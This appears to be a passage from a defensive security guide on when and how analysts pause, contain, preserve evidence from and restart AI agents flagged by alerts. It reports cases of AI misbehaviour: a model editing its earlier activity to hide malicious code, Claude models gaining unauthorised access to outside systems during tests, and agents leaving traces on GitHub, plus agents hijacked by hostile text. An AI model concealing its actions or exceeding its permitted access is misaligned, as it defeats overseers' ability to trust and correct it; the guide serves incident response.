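An analyst often has to decide whether to stop an agent before all the checks are complete. Let p be the chance that the alert is a real attack, L the loss that a pause would prevent, and C the cost of pausing a harmless agent. Pausing is worthwhile if:

p · L > (1 − p) · C, or p > C / (C + L)

Suppose pausing test-runner costs €200 in lost work, and an attack that continues while the analyst investigates costs €100,000. The threshold for pausing is then a 0.2% chance of an attack, or one in 500. If one alert in 4,900 is a real attack, an average alert is well below that threshold. If the credential check finds something ten times as common in attacks as in harmless alerts, the chance rises to about the threshold. If one alert in 1,600 is a real attack, evidence a little more than three times as common in attacks would be enough. A rise in attacks should therefore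 make analysts quicker to pause an agent, even while most alerts remain false.

The threshold is much higher for an agent that is expensive to interrupt. If stopping it halfway through a database change costs €20,000, the chance of an attack has to reach one in six to justify the pause. Companies can lower that cost by having agents save their progress and by defining points where they can stop without leaving a job half done. There appear to be no published figures on what wrongful pauses cost.

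A partial pause can be a good compromise. The company could block the agent's outside connections and writes but let it continue reading and running tests. This would stop the upload from build-14 with little disruption to Alice's work, unless her task needs those connections.

The speed of agents is a reason to automate the first response. But according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers do. A company has to keep its systems running, so it can't tolerate an agent that breaks things as easily as an attacker can. It is safer to automate steps that are easy to reverse, such as holding an upload for ten minutes, and to have a person decide whether to delete an agent or shut down a group of them.

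### Stopping the right thing

What the analyst should stop depends on which actor seems most likely:

| Likely actor | First step | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned agent | Contact the employee and limit the agent's access | The employee may still need a tool for the job |
| Hijacked agent | Pause the agent and block its token | The hostile text can hijack it again after a restart |
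| Intruder with stolen credentials | Revoke the credentials, including refresh tokens | The intruder may have created other accounts |
| Intruder's own agent | Isolate the machines it uses and revoke its credentials | It may have a foothold elsewhere |
| Sanctioned agent that went wrong by itself | Pause it and other agents with the same model and task | The task or its limits may need rewriting |

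If the analyst can't yet tell whether test-runner has been hijacked or its token stolen, it is best to pause the agent and revoke the token. Pausing the agent doesn't stop a thief who is using the token on another machine, and a hijacked agent may keep working after the token is revoked if it can find another credential on build-14.

The analyst should separately check for anything the agent installed or started, including background jobs and other agents. On Elastic's Mac, background jobs could have kept the tunnels open after Claude Code closed.

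Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the evaluation runs and isolated the relevant machines. It also cut off internal access to its most capable models. This broad response was sensible because several runs might have had the same problem, and it mainly delayed tests. A company that stopped every agent after one alert would lose far more work.

#### Keeping the evidence

The analyst should save the agent's context before ending its session. Temporary files and shells disappear when the session ends, and some of the conversation may exist only in the program's memory. Suspending the process or taking a snapshot of its virtual machine preserves more than killing the process. The analyst should save the conversation, the agent's notes and instruction files, the outputs it read, and a list of its background jobs.

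Copies the agent cannot access are especially important. When people publicly challenged Mythos 5's malicious code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An investigator who relied only on the public page would have found the edited version.

The saved context can also reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 stored transcripts. The fourth, from January, was discovered in August in transcripts the scan had left out. Anthropic then ran an automated first stage over about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found nothing else as serious. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 30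 days, the January incident would probably have stayed hidden.

#### Restarting the agent

A hijacked agent shouldn't resume from its old conversation, because the hostile instruction is still in it. The company should remove the source of that instruction, check the agent's notes for copies, replace its credentials and start a new session. If the agent went wrong by itself, a new session with the same task may produce the same behavior, so somebody has to narrow the task or remove the access that made the behavior possible.

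If the agent has acted on other organisations' systems, those organisations need to know as well. AISI told GitHub what its agents had done there, worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind, and notified the users they had contacted.
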